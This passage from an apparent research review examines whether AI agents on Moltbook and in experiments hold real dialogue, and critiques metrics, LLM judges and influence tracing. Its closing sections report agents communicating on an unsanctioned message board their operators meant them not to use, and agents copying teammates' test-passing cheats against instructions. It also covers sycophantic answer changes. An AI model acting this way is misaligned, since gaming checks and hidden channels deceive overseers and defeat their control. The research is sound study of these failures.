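Many of the agents' posts on Moltbook were not meant to start a conversation. Ayan found that 62.8 per cent of 2.19 million posts were token operations, mostly under MBC-20, a protocol that outside developers adapted from a Bitcoin scheme. An agent claims tokens by posting a short line of code that names the token and the amount. A program outside Moltbook reads these posts and credits the agent's account.

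Token posts greatly affect how often posts appear to meet with silence. Only 8.2 per cent of them received a comment, compared with 61.3 per cent of the other posts. Combining the two gives Moltbook's overall figure:

0.628 × 8.2 + 0.372 × 61.3 ≈ 28 per cent

Removing the token posts therefore more than doubles the share of posts with a comment. It affects nesting much less, because 83.7 per cent of comments were on the other posts. Even if every nested reply was on those other posts, the nesting rate would rise only from 6.6 to 7.9 per cent.

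The same reasoning applies to any material that someone might want to exclude. The nesting rate rises most if none of the excluded comments is nested, so

highest possible rate = original rate ÷ (1 − share of comments removed)

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four accounts wrote 131,399 of 405,707 comments (32.4 per cent). Nearly all of their comments with a readable timestamp dated from 5 February. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests that one operator ran all four from a script. The table shows how much excluding these comments or other material could raise the nesting rate.

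| Comments removed | Share removed | Nesting rate before | Highest possible rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those on token posts (Ayan) | 16% | 6.6% | 7.9% |
| Those by the four accounts (Li) | 32% | 6.2% | 9.2% |
| All that were neither substantive nor on topic (estimated from Shekkizhar and Earle) | About 70% | 5% | About 17% |

A researcher would have to discard 86 per cent of the Moltbook comments in Ayan's data, none of them nested replies, to raise Moltbook's share of nested replies to 48 per cent, the rate in the least nested Reddit community. Cleaning Reddit's data in the same way might also raise its rate.

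Cleaning the data could even make Moltbook's threads look flatter. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 20 accounts wrote 51.7 per cent of all nested comments. They excluded four submolts because a few authors dominated the replies. Three of those four had nesting rates above 10 per cent, while none of the five in the main analysis exceeded 7.8 per cent. Some of the little nesting that Moltbook has may therefore come from a few automated accounts.

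The timing counts against Ayan's argument that shallow threads and low reciprocity largely result from mixing token traffic with conversation. Token posting peaked on 9 February, when it made up 96 per cent of new posts, but Holtz had already found equally flat threads in January. Chen and colleagues removed spam before their analysis and still found a nesting rate of only 7.0 per cent in the period to 6 February. Ayan's own comparison of wording also suggests that token traffic doesn't fully explain the weak connection between comments and posts. Among conversational posts, the average embedding similarity between a comment and its post was 0.182, modestly higher than the 0.117 for random pairs.

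Chen and colleagues compared two copies of the site and found that Moltbook's operators had deleted 57,093 posts between 9 and 16 February, about 87 per cent of which matched the study's keywords for spam. The average number of comments per post still fell, from 31.7 before the wave of spam to 8.3 during it and 1.7 afterwards. The researchers conclude that removing spam doesn't by itself restore engagement.

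But the starting figure of 31.7 was inflated. It implies about 5.8 million comments over eleven days. Zerhoudi and colleagues count 2.2 million comments on the busiest day alone, and Ayan counts 4.4 million. Ayan dates the peak to 5 February, the day of the four accounts' flood. So between 38 and 75 per cent of the comments in that period may have come from one day. The later decline was partly due to the flood ending, so it is weak evidence about whether agents were losing interest in each other.

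These totals also show that Li's 405,707 comments were a small part of what was on the site by then, so the four accounts' share of all comments could have been quite different from 32 per cent.

### Owners who steer their agents

People direct some agents closely, which makes it harder to attribute the scores to AI. Li tried to identify these agents from the timing of their posts. An agent on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, but occasional prompts from its owner will make them uneven. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their average. Of 7,807 authors with at least three posts, 26.5 per cent were regular (below 0.5) and 36.8 per cent irregular (above 1.0). Li interprets the irregular pattern as a sign of human prompting, but had no agents known to be autonomous or human-prompted to test the method on.

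Li's method can misclassify an agent that nobody is steering. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours in early February. Suppose an agent has ten intervals of four hours and one of 44 hours because of the shutdown. Its average interval is 7.6 hours and the standard deviation is 11.5 hours, so its coefficient of variation is 1.5 and the method would class it as irregular. Li's description of the method includes no correction for the shutdown.

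This also weakens Li's main check. Among authors who posted within six hours of the site's return, 87.7 per cent were classed as irregular, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li infers that people had restarted these agents by hand. But the shutdown left a long gap in the record of any author who posted both before and after it, and that gap may have made many of them look irregular.

Zerhoudi and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion, taking uneven timing as a sign of automated scripts. Of the 100 most active agents still running near the end of their study, 99 posted and commented in rapid bursts separated by pauses. Irregular timing alone can't distinguish a human from a script.

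It is also unclear how many people were behind the accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 99.99 per cent of the X accounts linked to agents controlled one agent each, and conclude that there were no bot farms, but one person can open many X accounts. Most of the linked accounts had no followers, and 71.1 per cent had neither a profile picture nor a description. Li found 1,448 groups of agents with nearly identical names, including one group of 167. These groups are easier to explain if some owners ran many agents.

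Asking owners gives more direct evidence. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. About 94 per cent of those surveyed had changed their agent's setup, and about two-thirds did so at least weekly. One interviewee broadened his agent's subject from food affordability to finance because the agent kept responding to the same things. Another paid little attention to what his agent posted, as long as the posts gained karma. The typical owner is probably less involved than those surveyed, because the survey covered only active agents whose writing was more distinctive than average, and fewer than one in five of the owners contacted gave usable answers.

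None of these studies reports nesting or author return separately for steered and unsteered agents, so steering could have raised or lowered the scores. An owner lowers them by asking an agent for one promotional post and raises them by telling it to answer its critics.

### What the checklist told agents to do

Most agents that follow Moltbook's routine fetch a checklist from the site at each visit, so changes to that file can show how far instructions shape behaviour. Zerhoudi and colleagues used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to recover 41 copies of three instruction files archived between 30 January and 5 March. They found six changes between successive copies and compared activity in the week before and the week after each one, though they had only four days of data after the last change.

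| Date | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Median wait for a first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions fell by 88% |
| 14 February | Rule against promoting cryptocurrency in the general submolt | Crypto posts there fell by 83% |
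| 25 February | A puzzle to solve before a post appears, and looser rules on following | Posts rose by 160% |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with replies as the top priority | Posts fell by 48% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints work but advice doesn't. Their main example of advice is upvoting, which an instruction file had long recommended, yet 97.3 per cent of comments had no upvotes. The share with an upvote rose once the new checklist made upvoting an explicit step.

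The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it sounds. The share of upvoted comments rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent, and the share of upvoted posts fell slightly. The comment limit was nominally a hard constraint, yet five days later Li's four accounts posted more than 118,000 comments in one day. The rule against crypto promotion was a written request, and so was the new checklist's instruction not to post "just because it's been a while", which Zerhoudi and colleagues credit with halving the number of posts. It would be better to distinguish limits the server enforces from instructions an agent's software can ignore.

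Other events overlapped with the changes. The 88 per cent fall in first-day activity compares a week that included the flood of 5 February with a week that included the peak of token minting, when 73,750 agents made their first post on a single day. Many of these may have been minting accounts that would have written few comments under any rules. New agents averaged 3.57 posts on their first day after the change, although the new limit was three, so the limit can't have applied to everyone.

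The change of about 1 March is the only real test for author return, because it added the step in which agents read replies to their own posts. The share of threads in which the original author took part went from 13.1 to 12.7 per cent, when one would expect it to rise.

That result is too weak to show that the instruction failed. Zerhoudi and colleagues divided the data at 5 March, when the archive first captured the new checklist, so the "before" period probably includes several days when agents were already using it. The threads in the "after" period were at most four days old when data collection ended, so their authors had less time to return. The new instruction also couldn't affect accounts that never loaded the checklist, such as one that acted at a median interval of 0.012 seconds.

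Zerhoudi and colleagues give inconsistent explanations for authors' absence. In one place they class it as model-driven because it persisted through all six changes, but elsewhere they blame the missing step for reading replies and call the problem fixable. Five of the changes had nothing to do with reading replies, so persistence through them is not evidence that the models were responsible. The missing step remains a plausible cause that nobody has tested properly.

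### Showing models the challenge

Zhang and colleagues tested the models more directly by simulating what an agent would see after another user had challenged it. They used five exchanges, one for each subject in their comparison with Reddit, each made up of a claim and a challenge written by people. They combined each exchange with ten personas, such as a deferential or a confident agent, and asked a model to write the next reply. They also varied three conditions:

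- The model either saw the challenge or learned only that a reply existed.
- It either received a notice that someone had replied to its post or did not.
- The prompt either included or left out a sentence suggesting that the discussion would continue.

That gives eight combinations of conditions. Zhang and colleagues ran each combination on 50 pairs of exchange and persona at three temperatures (temperature controls how much a model's answers vary), generating ten replies each time. This came to 8 × 50 × 3 × 10 = 12,000 replies per model, or 48,000 for the four models. They then searched the replies for the same repair phrases they had looked for on Moltbook.

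| Model | Replies with a repair phrase, challenge visible | Challenge hidden | Effect of notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 52% | 42% | +17 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 11% | −5 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67% | 31% | +28 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 8% | +4 points |

Every model used more repair phrases when shown the challenge, at every temperature. Showing the challenge had a larger effect than notification in every model except gpt-oss-20B. The sentence about further discussion made little difference, but the effect of real opportunities for further turns remains largely untested, because each model wrote only one reply with or without that sentence.

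A visible challenge also makes the prompt longer, which might have affected the result. To test this, Zhang and colleagues generated another 1,800 replies with GPT-5.4, replacing the challenge with an on-topic comment of the same length that didn't disagree. Repair phrases appeared in 7.3 per cent of these replies, compared with 40.9 per cent when the prompt included the real challenge and 7.8 per cent when it included no text from the reply. The extra length therefore wasn't responsible, but the model might still have been responding to the general language of disagreement rather than the particular objection. Showing it a challenge to some other claim would test this.

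Repair phrases are also an imperfect sign of repair, because the search list includes "sorry", "updated" and "thanks for", which a polite reply can easily contain. Even when the challenge was hidden and gpt-oss-20B had no criticism to answer, 42 per cent of its replies contained a listed phrase. The difference between the visible and hidden conditions is therefore more informative than either percentage alone.

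### What the experiment leaves unexplained

The experiment begins at the point most Moltbook authors never reached, since every simulated agent had to write a reply. It tests what models write once they have returned to a thread, and can't show why agents seldom return. The two steps combine as

chance of repair = chance that the author returns × chance of repair after returning

On Moltbook, authors returned after 1.2 per cent of challenges. If they had then used repair phrases as often as GPT-5.4 did when it saw the challenge, repair would have followed about 0.5 per cent of challenges (0.012 × 0.41). In fact, 0.35 per cent of challenges had a repair phrase anywhere below them. With so few cases, the two figures are compatible. Repair could therefore be scarce almost entirely because authors rarely returned, even if the agents were as ready to repair as GPT-5.4 was in the experiment.

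Zhang and colleagues conclude that the platform's design accounts for much of the gap, though not all of it. They point out that GPT-5.4 used repair phrases in 2.2 to 3.2 per cent of replies even when the challenge was hidden and the model received no notification, while they detected no direct repairs on Moltbook. But the first figure is a share of replies that a model had to write, and the second is a share of challenges, most of which received no reply. The difference between them therefore doesn't measure how much of the gap remains after accounting for platform design.

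The experiment also does not show that making challenges visible would bring authors back. In Eichhorn and colleagues' experiment, agents saw a request for data and ignored it. An agent visiting Moltbook can likewise read a challenge and decide to upvote something else. A more realistic experiment would give the model a whole visit, including a feed, a checklist and a thread containing the challenge, and let it choose what to do.

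The four models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment may also not represent Moltbook's agents well. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5 per cent of agents named their model in their profile, but of those that did, 89 per cent named Claude, which the experiment didn't include. Three of the four models were also small by the standards of early 2026.

### From the system to its models

The low scores are good evidence about Moltbook as it operated in early 2026. Its agents usually failed to answer criticism or correct their own mistakes, whether because of the model, the checklist or an owner who had lost interest. A company can use such scores to test whether its own group of agents corrects itself under the conditions in which it will run.

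The scores are much weaker evidence about language models, because the same model could score very differently if its owner told it to defend its claims or if the platform loaded replies at the start of each visit. Researchers therefore can't use Moltbook's reply rates to rank models or to conclude that models can't sustain a discussion. Nobody has shown that a better platform would produce discussion like Reddit's, either.

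Some scores depend less on the platform than others. An agent may never load the replies to its post, but an agent that comments on a post has normally loaded at least part of it. A missing notification therefore probably doesn't explain a generic comment. The model may still not be responsible, because a script can add a prepared comment without passing the post's text to any model.

To separate these causes, researchers could run the same agents on two versions of a forum, one that shows authors the replies to their posts and one that doesn't, and have groups of people use both. People might also score badly on a forum built around short, routine visits, since the students in Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment often left before anyone could answer them. If people and agents did equally badly when replies were hidden and equally well when they were shown, the platform would be the main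 cause. If agents still rarely answered the replies they were shown, the cause would have to be the models or how their owners had set them up.

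## Can text score as dialogue when no exchange takes place?

Text can score almost perfectly on most of the measures when no exchange takes place. Developers train language models to produce a fitting next turn, so a model that receives a message and an instruction to reply will usually write something that looks like uptake. Shekkizhar and Earle suggest that this is why nested replies on Moltbook looked more engaged than top-level comments. If Moltbook's scores include such false positives, it had even less real exchange than its low scores indicate. False positives matter more for agent forums that score well, which may include Moltbook now that its checklist sends agents back to their threads.

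### A stuck pair with excellent scores

In *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of agents to write "a mathematical game of Fibonacci" in C. A Designer agent made suggestions and a Programmer agent wrote code, while a script passed messages between them for up to 10,000 rounds. The researchers tried 12 pairings of seven open models and measured how much each Programmer message overlapped with the Designer message before it, using two standard scores that run from 0 to 1. BLEU is roughly the share of the reply's wording that comes from the earlier message, and ROUGE is the share of the earlier message that reappears in the reply.

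With Qwen3 as Designer and DeepSeek-R1 as Programmer, BLEU stayed at 1.0, so the Programmer was copying the Designer word for word. The pair began with a correct program, lost it after three rounds and repeated itself for 9,678 rounds. If these agents had done the same in a forum thread, each answering the other, nearly every comment would be nested and the thread would be thousands of levels deep. Reciprocity would be 1, re-entry would be close to 1, and almost every comment would have a reply from the agent it addressed. The repetition would show only in information gain, the share of a comment's words that are new to the thread, which would fall to zero.

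Copying doesn't mean the work failed, though. When paired with itself, DeepSeek-R1 kept repeating for 7,655 rounds, and it was the only pairing that kept a correct program from the first round to the last. Basu and colleagues suggest that repetition may sometimes work as gradual refinement. A simpler explanation is that the program was already right in the first round and copying preserved it. Two other pairings had high overlap that varied from round to round, which the researchers take as a sign of meaningful alignment. All the C code from those pairings compiled, but neither ever produced the required program.

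### Cheaper ways to inflate a score

An agent can raise its word overlap without copying a whole message. Suppose one agent writes "The update reset my file permissions" and another replies "So the update reset your file permissions. Fascinating." The two messages share four of their five distinct content words, so the overlap is 0.8. The restatement would also raise embedding similarity.

Rewording can also inflate information gain scores. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) describes "polite loops", in which an agent sends a fluent, on-topic message, the other side rejects it, and the agent tries the same approach again in new words. A measure that counts new words would score each attempt as a new contribution.

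Such loops add depth and also occur outside controlled tasks. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that agents with access to email, Discord and a file system could fall into conversational loops that used up resources. It also cites earlier work that found circular exchanges across seven multi-agent frameworks.

A long exchange may also depend little on its topic. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They report that when a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation ended in a style characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. Their score for this is weak evidence. It is the average squared distance between two models' final messages, divided by the spread of one model's own messages. They treat any value above 1 as separation, but the average distance already includes the spread, so the score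 exceeds 1 for any two groups that vary at all, and two identical groups would score 2. Seven of the eight models scored between 1.5 and 2.4. The plots show separate regions and repeated runs ended in similar places, so the pattern may be real, but its strength is uncertain.

Ko and Geiping also found that when a model debated a different model, it shifted toward its partner's style, though some models shifted much more than others. The partner's messages therefore had an effect, even in conversations that were partly predictable from the models involved.

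Anyone who runs several accounts can easily raise reciprocity. Li found one group of 167 Moltbook agents with nearly identical names. If all of them had replied to one another, they would have formed 167 × 166 ÷ 2 = 13,861 mutual pairs. Adding these to a network with 100,000 linked pairs and a reciprocity of 1 per cent would raise its reciprocity to 13 per cent. Merging accounts with the same listed owner wouldn't catch an operator who used several X accounts.

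Repair phrases are even easier to produce without an exchange. Zhang and colleagues warn that their search finds wording that resembles a concession, which isn't necessarily a repair. Human annotators confirmed 91 per cent of the repairs it detected, but about 48 of the 60 comments in that check came from Reddit. The phrases are much less reliable evidence of repair in text by models. Some models used them often in the experiment where they couldn't see the criticism they were answering.

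People also concede without changing anything. Zhang and colleagues illustrate public correction with a Reddit user who asked why people need to find meaning in life. Another user objected that this was like asking why we need to breathe. The first answered, "Yeah I guess you're right. But it's still interesting to wonder", and continued with the question. This is a real exchange because each reply depends on the one before, but it corrected very little.

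Finally, agents can score on stance without considering what others have said. An agent that writes "Exactly" under every comment scores as agreeing every time without evaluating anything. Some of the agents in the Fibonacci study encouraged each other with lines such as "Let's ride this momentum!" when they had no working game. Hua and colleagues point out that people also agree to show affiliation, and that their codes can't distinguish this from independent judgement. Disagreement can be just as automatic. In Ko and Geiping's main experiments, one agent opposed the other because it was instructed to, so a high rate of challenges there would be weak evidence of how either agent had received the other's arguments.

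### Repairs that make things worse

An agent may not only apologise but also change its answer without having found the problem. Lachenmaier and colleagues gave five models a set of mathematics problems, 2,600 of which have no answer. In one of these, Faye places −6 crayons in each of 16 rows, and the model has to say how many crayons she has. A careful reader would question the negative number of crayons, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 multiplied the numbers and answered −96.

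Depending on the model, only 18 to 45 per cent of first responses identified the unanswerable problems as unanswerable. Of the responses that failed to do so, 42 to 70 per cent still mentioned the flaw in the problem, though these figures come from a simple classifier with 75 per cent accuracy. The researchers suggest that training on human feedback rewards models more for being helpful and compliant than for withholding an answer.

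When the researchers then asked "Are you sure?", the DeepSeek model changed many of its answers but improved few. For every 100 solvable problems, it gave up about 41 correct answers and fixed about three wrong ones. Counting these changes as repairs would be misleading, because most of them made the answer worse.

When asked "Shouldn't it be 36?", Claude gave that wrong answer 1,127 times across the 2,600 unanswerable problems. It also corrected only 13 per cent of its wrong answers to these problems, compared with at least 34 per cent without the suggestion.

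Newer models may do better, but the results suggest that a well-formed repair is not reliable evidence of understanding. A model that gives in to any objection can write the same words as one that has found its error. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know whether the objection was right, or at least to see how the model responds to a wrong objection.

### Asking for clarification

Repair can also begin with a clarifying question. Such questions are part of grounding, the process by which speakers establish that they understand each other. According to 2024 research by Shaikh and others, cited in *Is That Clear?* (2026) and *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), language models do much less grounding than people and tend to respond as if understanding were already shared. One possible reason, according to *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), is that rating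 replies one at a time gives a question no credit for the better answer it makes possible later.

By contrast, Lachenmaier and colleagues cite studies in which models asked more clarifying questions than people did, and asked more as the conversation went on. People usually give up after one or two attempts. The tasks differed, which may explain the conflicting results. In both sets of studies, the models' questions were poorly matched to what they needed to know, so the number of questions doesn't reliably show how well a model understands its partner.

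A fall in repairs may be a good sign. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains that partners who have built common ground use fewer words and need fewer clarifications and repairs. If repairs became more common on an agent forum, the agents might be taking more care, or they might be misunderstanding each other more often.

Clarifying questions can also affect people's opinion of an agent. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that when an agent explains what it didn't understand and offers options, users have more trust that it is processing what they write. The paper adds that grounding doesn't guarantee that what follows is right.

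### Twelve baskets

Researchers studying forums rarely know what an agent took a message to mean. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, used a game that reveals misunderstandings. A director describes 12 pictured baskets in order. A matcher, who sees those baskets and four others, has to pick out the 12 and put them in the same order. The two can write to each other as much as they like, and they play four rounds with the same baskets in different orders.

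The 32 human pairs improved from 80 per cent accuracy to more than 90 and used fewer words over time. One pair ended up calling a basket the "scary rodent". The 18 pairs of GPT-5.2 agents fell from 92 per cent accuracy to 77. They used about three times as many words as the human pairs in the first round, and no fewer in later rounds.

The agents appeared to ground more thoroughly than the people did. Human matchers typed "ok" or "got it", whereas the agents typically repeated the whole description back, which Clark and Schaefer rank among the strongest evidence of understanding. At least 60 per cent of the content words in an agent's description had appeared in its description of the same basket in the previous round, compared with a little over half for people. Agents also kept asking for confirmation whether or not they needed it. Sometimes the director answered such a question, which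 seemed to complete a repair, but the matcher then chose the wrong basket.

The fall in accuracy may depend on the settings. In the main experiment, GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning turned off so that it would reply quickly. The researchers later tried other settings, with at most two pairs for each.

| Reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (18 pairs) | 92% | 90% | 84% | 77% |
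| Low | 100% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| Medium | 92% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| High | 92% | 92% | 83% | 100% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that reasoning produced no common ground either, because accuracy did not rise steadily. But these pairs started so close to 100 per cent that they had little room to improve, and one misplaced basket in a game lowers accuracy by eight points. The agents with reasoning may have understood each other quite well, but they still wrote long, repetitive descriptions, so it was hard to tell from their wording whether they would choose the right basket.

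### When a model marks the work

A language model can read both messages and judge whether one engages with the other, but it may be similar to the model that wrote them. Hua and colleagues warn that their judge, their coder and an unknown share of Moltbook's agents may belong to the same model family. They used Claude to identify gossip, and Claude was also the model that Moltbook agents named most often, though few named one. A judge might count a smooth restatement as engagement because it would have written something similar.

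Human checks of their coding showed that a model judge can be too strict with agents as well as too lenient. Two people decided which of 80 replies were off topic. They agreed very closely with each other (a kappa of 0.92) but much less with the model (0.35 and 0.40). Nearly all the model's errors were Moltbook comments that it had discarded as off topic but both people considered relevant. The finding that nearly half of the coded Moltbook comments were off topic is therefore probably an overestimate.

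Adding a judge from another company is a common safeguard. In Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 99.1 per cent of 1,004 challenges on Moltbook, but in 980 of these both models found no repair. They agreed on 15 of the 24 cases that at least one of them called a repair, and on 106 of 242 such cases on Reddit.

Models from different companies can also make the same mistake. In one Moltbook thread, a bystander gave a substantive response to a challenge, and the challenged author never returned. Under the instructions, repair by any participant counted, and the human annotator counted this one. Both models rejected it, apparently because they gave more weight to the author's absence. More human annotation would expose more of these errors.

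Comparing a judge with automatic measures doesn't solve the problem either. Shekkizhar and Earle found that their judge's ratings of how specifically a comment addressed its post correlated with word overlap (0.56) and with the embedding measure (0.59), and they take this as validation of the automatic measures. But a comment that restates its post may score well on all three, so the correlations can't show whether the measures share the weakness of rewarding restatement.

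Researchers could mix replies from other threads in with the genuine ones without telling the judge. If it labelled 30 per cent of the genuine replies responsive and 12 per cent of the misplaced ones, they would know that many of its positive verdicts didn't depend on the message being answered.

### Harder tests

The same idea can test the replies themselves. A reader gets five comments from one thread, with their replies shuffled, and tries to match each reply to its comment. Guessing would get one in five right on average. This test is stricter than specificity and Demszky and colleagues' classifier, which rely on comparisons with random texts, because all five comments come from the same thread.

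A reply that copies its parent would easily pass a shuffling test, because the repeated words make the two easy to match. Removing the shared words before matching would reduce the problem. Some good replies would fail the test, though, such as "Thanks, that worked," which could follow almost any piece of advice.

In a replacement test, a researcher changes the parent message and checks whether the reply changes to match. This requires access to the agent, or at least to its model and instructions. The researcher could change "my nightly script stopped" to "my hourly script stopped" and generate the reply again. Because a model's replies vary from run to run, replies to the changed message have to differ from the original replies more than replies to the same message differ from each other. Zhang and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale when they replaced a challenge with a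 neutral comment. Changing a single fact would show more precisely what the model was responding to.

A changed reply isn't necessarily a better one. When Lachenmaier and colleagues replaced "Are you sure?" with "Shouldn't it be 36?", many answers changed, which shows that the models were using the previous turn, but using it badly. Researchers therefore need to decide beforehand what change would be suitable. For the script, advice about what happens overnight should disappear.

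The third test uses what *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) calls the third position, where the first speaker can confirm or correct the understanding that a response displayed. A researcher could give an agent two versions of the response, one accurate and one mistaken, and calculate

third-turn score = Pr(correction | mistaken response) − Pr(correction | accurate response)

If an agent has posted that its script never starts, it should correct someone who replies "So it runs at noon?" but not someone who replies "So nothing happens at all?" An agent scores 0 if it answers "Exactly!" to both replies or objects to both. Copying doesn't help, because the agent has to compare each reply with its original post.

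A weaker version would work on existing threads. Researchers could collect replies that plainly misread a post and check whether the author, if they return, points out the mistake. Early Moltbook would provide few cases because its authors rarely came back.

### Is displayed understanding enough?

Some readers may feel that these tests ask for more than conversation analysis does and hold agents to a standard that people don't have to meet, since people also rely on what the next turn displays. If an agent treats a post as a complaint and the post's author accepts this, the complaint has been understood well enough for that conversation, whatever happens inside the model.

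But a series of suitable replies can hide a serious mistake. Abbaschian calls it an undetected misunderstanding when two parties understand a message differently and neither notices. He imagines a head of state who asks an AI assistant to prepare a letter to the defence ministry without saying whether the ministry should plan an action or carry it out. The assistant assumes the more consequential meaning. The ministry's own assistant treats the letter as an order, and the minister takes the lack of hedging in its summary as a sign of urgency. Each message fits the one before it, so nobody asks for clarification.

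The same can happen between people, so a case like this doesn't prove that language models lack understanding. But it does make a fitting reply only provisional evidence of understanding. Conversation analysts already accept this in part, because they allow later turns to correct what an earlier reply seemed to display. In the basket game, later actions can correct it too. "Placed the tall open cylindrical hamper-style basket" is a clear display of understanding, and the basket's position on the screen shows whether the display was accurate, regardless of what the model experiences or represents.

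How much evidence is enough therefore depends on the claim. Displayed understanding is reasonably enough for describing how a thread is organised, but anyone who expects an agent to act on what it has acknowledged needs to see what it does afterwards, perhaps much later. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* examines whether what an agent and a user have settled survives when software compresses their conversation into stored memory and retrieves it in another session. An agent may write "Understood, I won't post the access key again" and have no record of that agreement in its next session.

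## Can agents influence one another without visible dialogue?

Agents can influence one another without replying, and in experiments the effect is sometimes large. Suppose an agent posts that last night's update broke backup scripts and that changing one permission setting fixes them. Thirty other agents read the post and change the setting without commenting.

Measures based on replies would miss all of this. The post has no comments, so it adds nothing to the nesting rate, thread depth or reciprocity, and researchers have no comment to score for specificity and no challenge to include in the follow-up rate. A tally of posts without comments would count it the same way as a post that nobody read.

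To find the influence, a researcher has to look at what the other agents did later. Their posts might repeat the link or an unusual phrase from the original, and any scripts they publish might contain the setting. The setting alone is weak evidence, because agents that run on the same model and have the same problem could easily find the same fix independently. An arbitrary detail is stronger evidence. If the original misspells a file name and the misspelling appears in other agents' scripts, they almost certainly copied it, either from the post or from another copy.

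The platform's operator could run a stronger test by showing the post to a random half of the agents and calculating

effect of the post = Pr(fix | shown the post) − Pr(fix | not shown it)

Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared environment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of ants, which deposit pheromone on a successful route, attracting other ants to it without signalling to them directly. Software agents may leave traces in shared documents, code repositories or task queues.

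### Tracing phrases on Moltbook

In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, Yee and Koh (2026) tried to trace influence in three weeks of Moltbook data. They looked for sequences of two to five words that appeared in posts by at least two agents, and treated the earliest post as the source. They found 10,323 of these "cascades" and classed 10,000 as textual, 317 as spreading a skill and six as spreading a behaviour. The class depended on the submolt of the first post, so a "skill cascade" is not evidence that any agent acquired a skill.

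Many of these cascades are probably ordinary phrases. They add up to 8.6 million "adoptions", about 830 per cascade, in a dataset of 2.73 million interactions. The exposure results are also hard to interpret. In one analysis, agents became more likely to adopt a phrase after the first few exposures, but in another, each additional exposure was associated with a 47 per cent lower rate of adoption. Yee and Koh describe both results as saturation, but the second would mean that exposure discouraged adoption from the start.

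Yee and Koh acknowledge that the method also misses influence when an agent adopts an idea in different words. It would not detect an agent that changed its permission setting without saying so. For the same reason, the earlier finding that agents' posts barely shifted toward what they had commented on doesn't rule out influence on what the agents do elsewhere.

Li, Han and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that observational data generally can't separate influence from the tendency of similar individuals to gather in the same place. Better text matching wouldn't solve this problem, but experiments can separate the two by controlling what each agent sees.

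### Coordination through a shared store

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a store where they could save values under names of their choice. The instructions described the store as each agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents, but all four shared it.

Two of the agents each held half of a problem. In one run, the first had to add up the digits of 861298 and the second those of 659838. Both had to report the product of the two sums, but neither had the other's number. Each saved its own sum to the store, checked the store again and found a value it hadn't written. Both then submitted the right answer, 34 × 39 = 1,326.

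With a shared store, both agents succeeded in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description. When each agent had a private store with the same commands, no pair succeeded in either the original or the rebuilt experiment, so the information must have passed through the shared store. No agent sent a message, so a reply count would have been zero in every run.

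One routine instruction, "check your workspace again before submitting", strongly affected whether the agents found each other's results. GPT-6 Astra agents read another agent's entry in all 50 runs with the instruction, but in only one without it. Moltbook's early checklist may have limited replies in a similar way, because it didn't include a step for going back to look.

Counting what agents read would overstate how much they influence one another. In the run described above, the other two agents had separate problems but happened to save their answers under the same name. One of them looked up its own answer, 52, and found 77 instead. It judged 77 to be wrong and submitted 52. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe et al., 2019) distinguishes "positive signaling", where a message carries information about its sender's observations or intended action, from "positive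 listening", where it changes the receiver's beliefs or behaviour. The value 77 carried information but didn't change the answer the agent submitted.

Agents can also hold a dialogue where nobody expects one. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the evaluation group METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026.

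### Copying a teammate's conduct

Agents can pick up behavior as well as facts from each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions told agents not to write code aimed at passing it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. In most of the team experiments, agents could open a file showing their teammates' code and whether the automatic check had accepted it.

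Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. These figures apparently come from teams in which agents started cheating on their own. Some problems may have been so tempting that several teammates cheated on them without influencing one another. In a later experiment, Vaid avoided this difficulty by planting the cheats and varying their number.

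| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate by 41 to 77 percentage points. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

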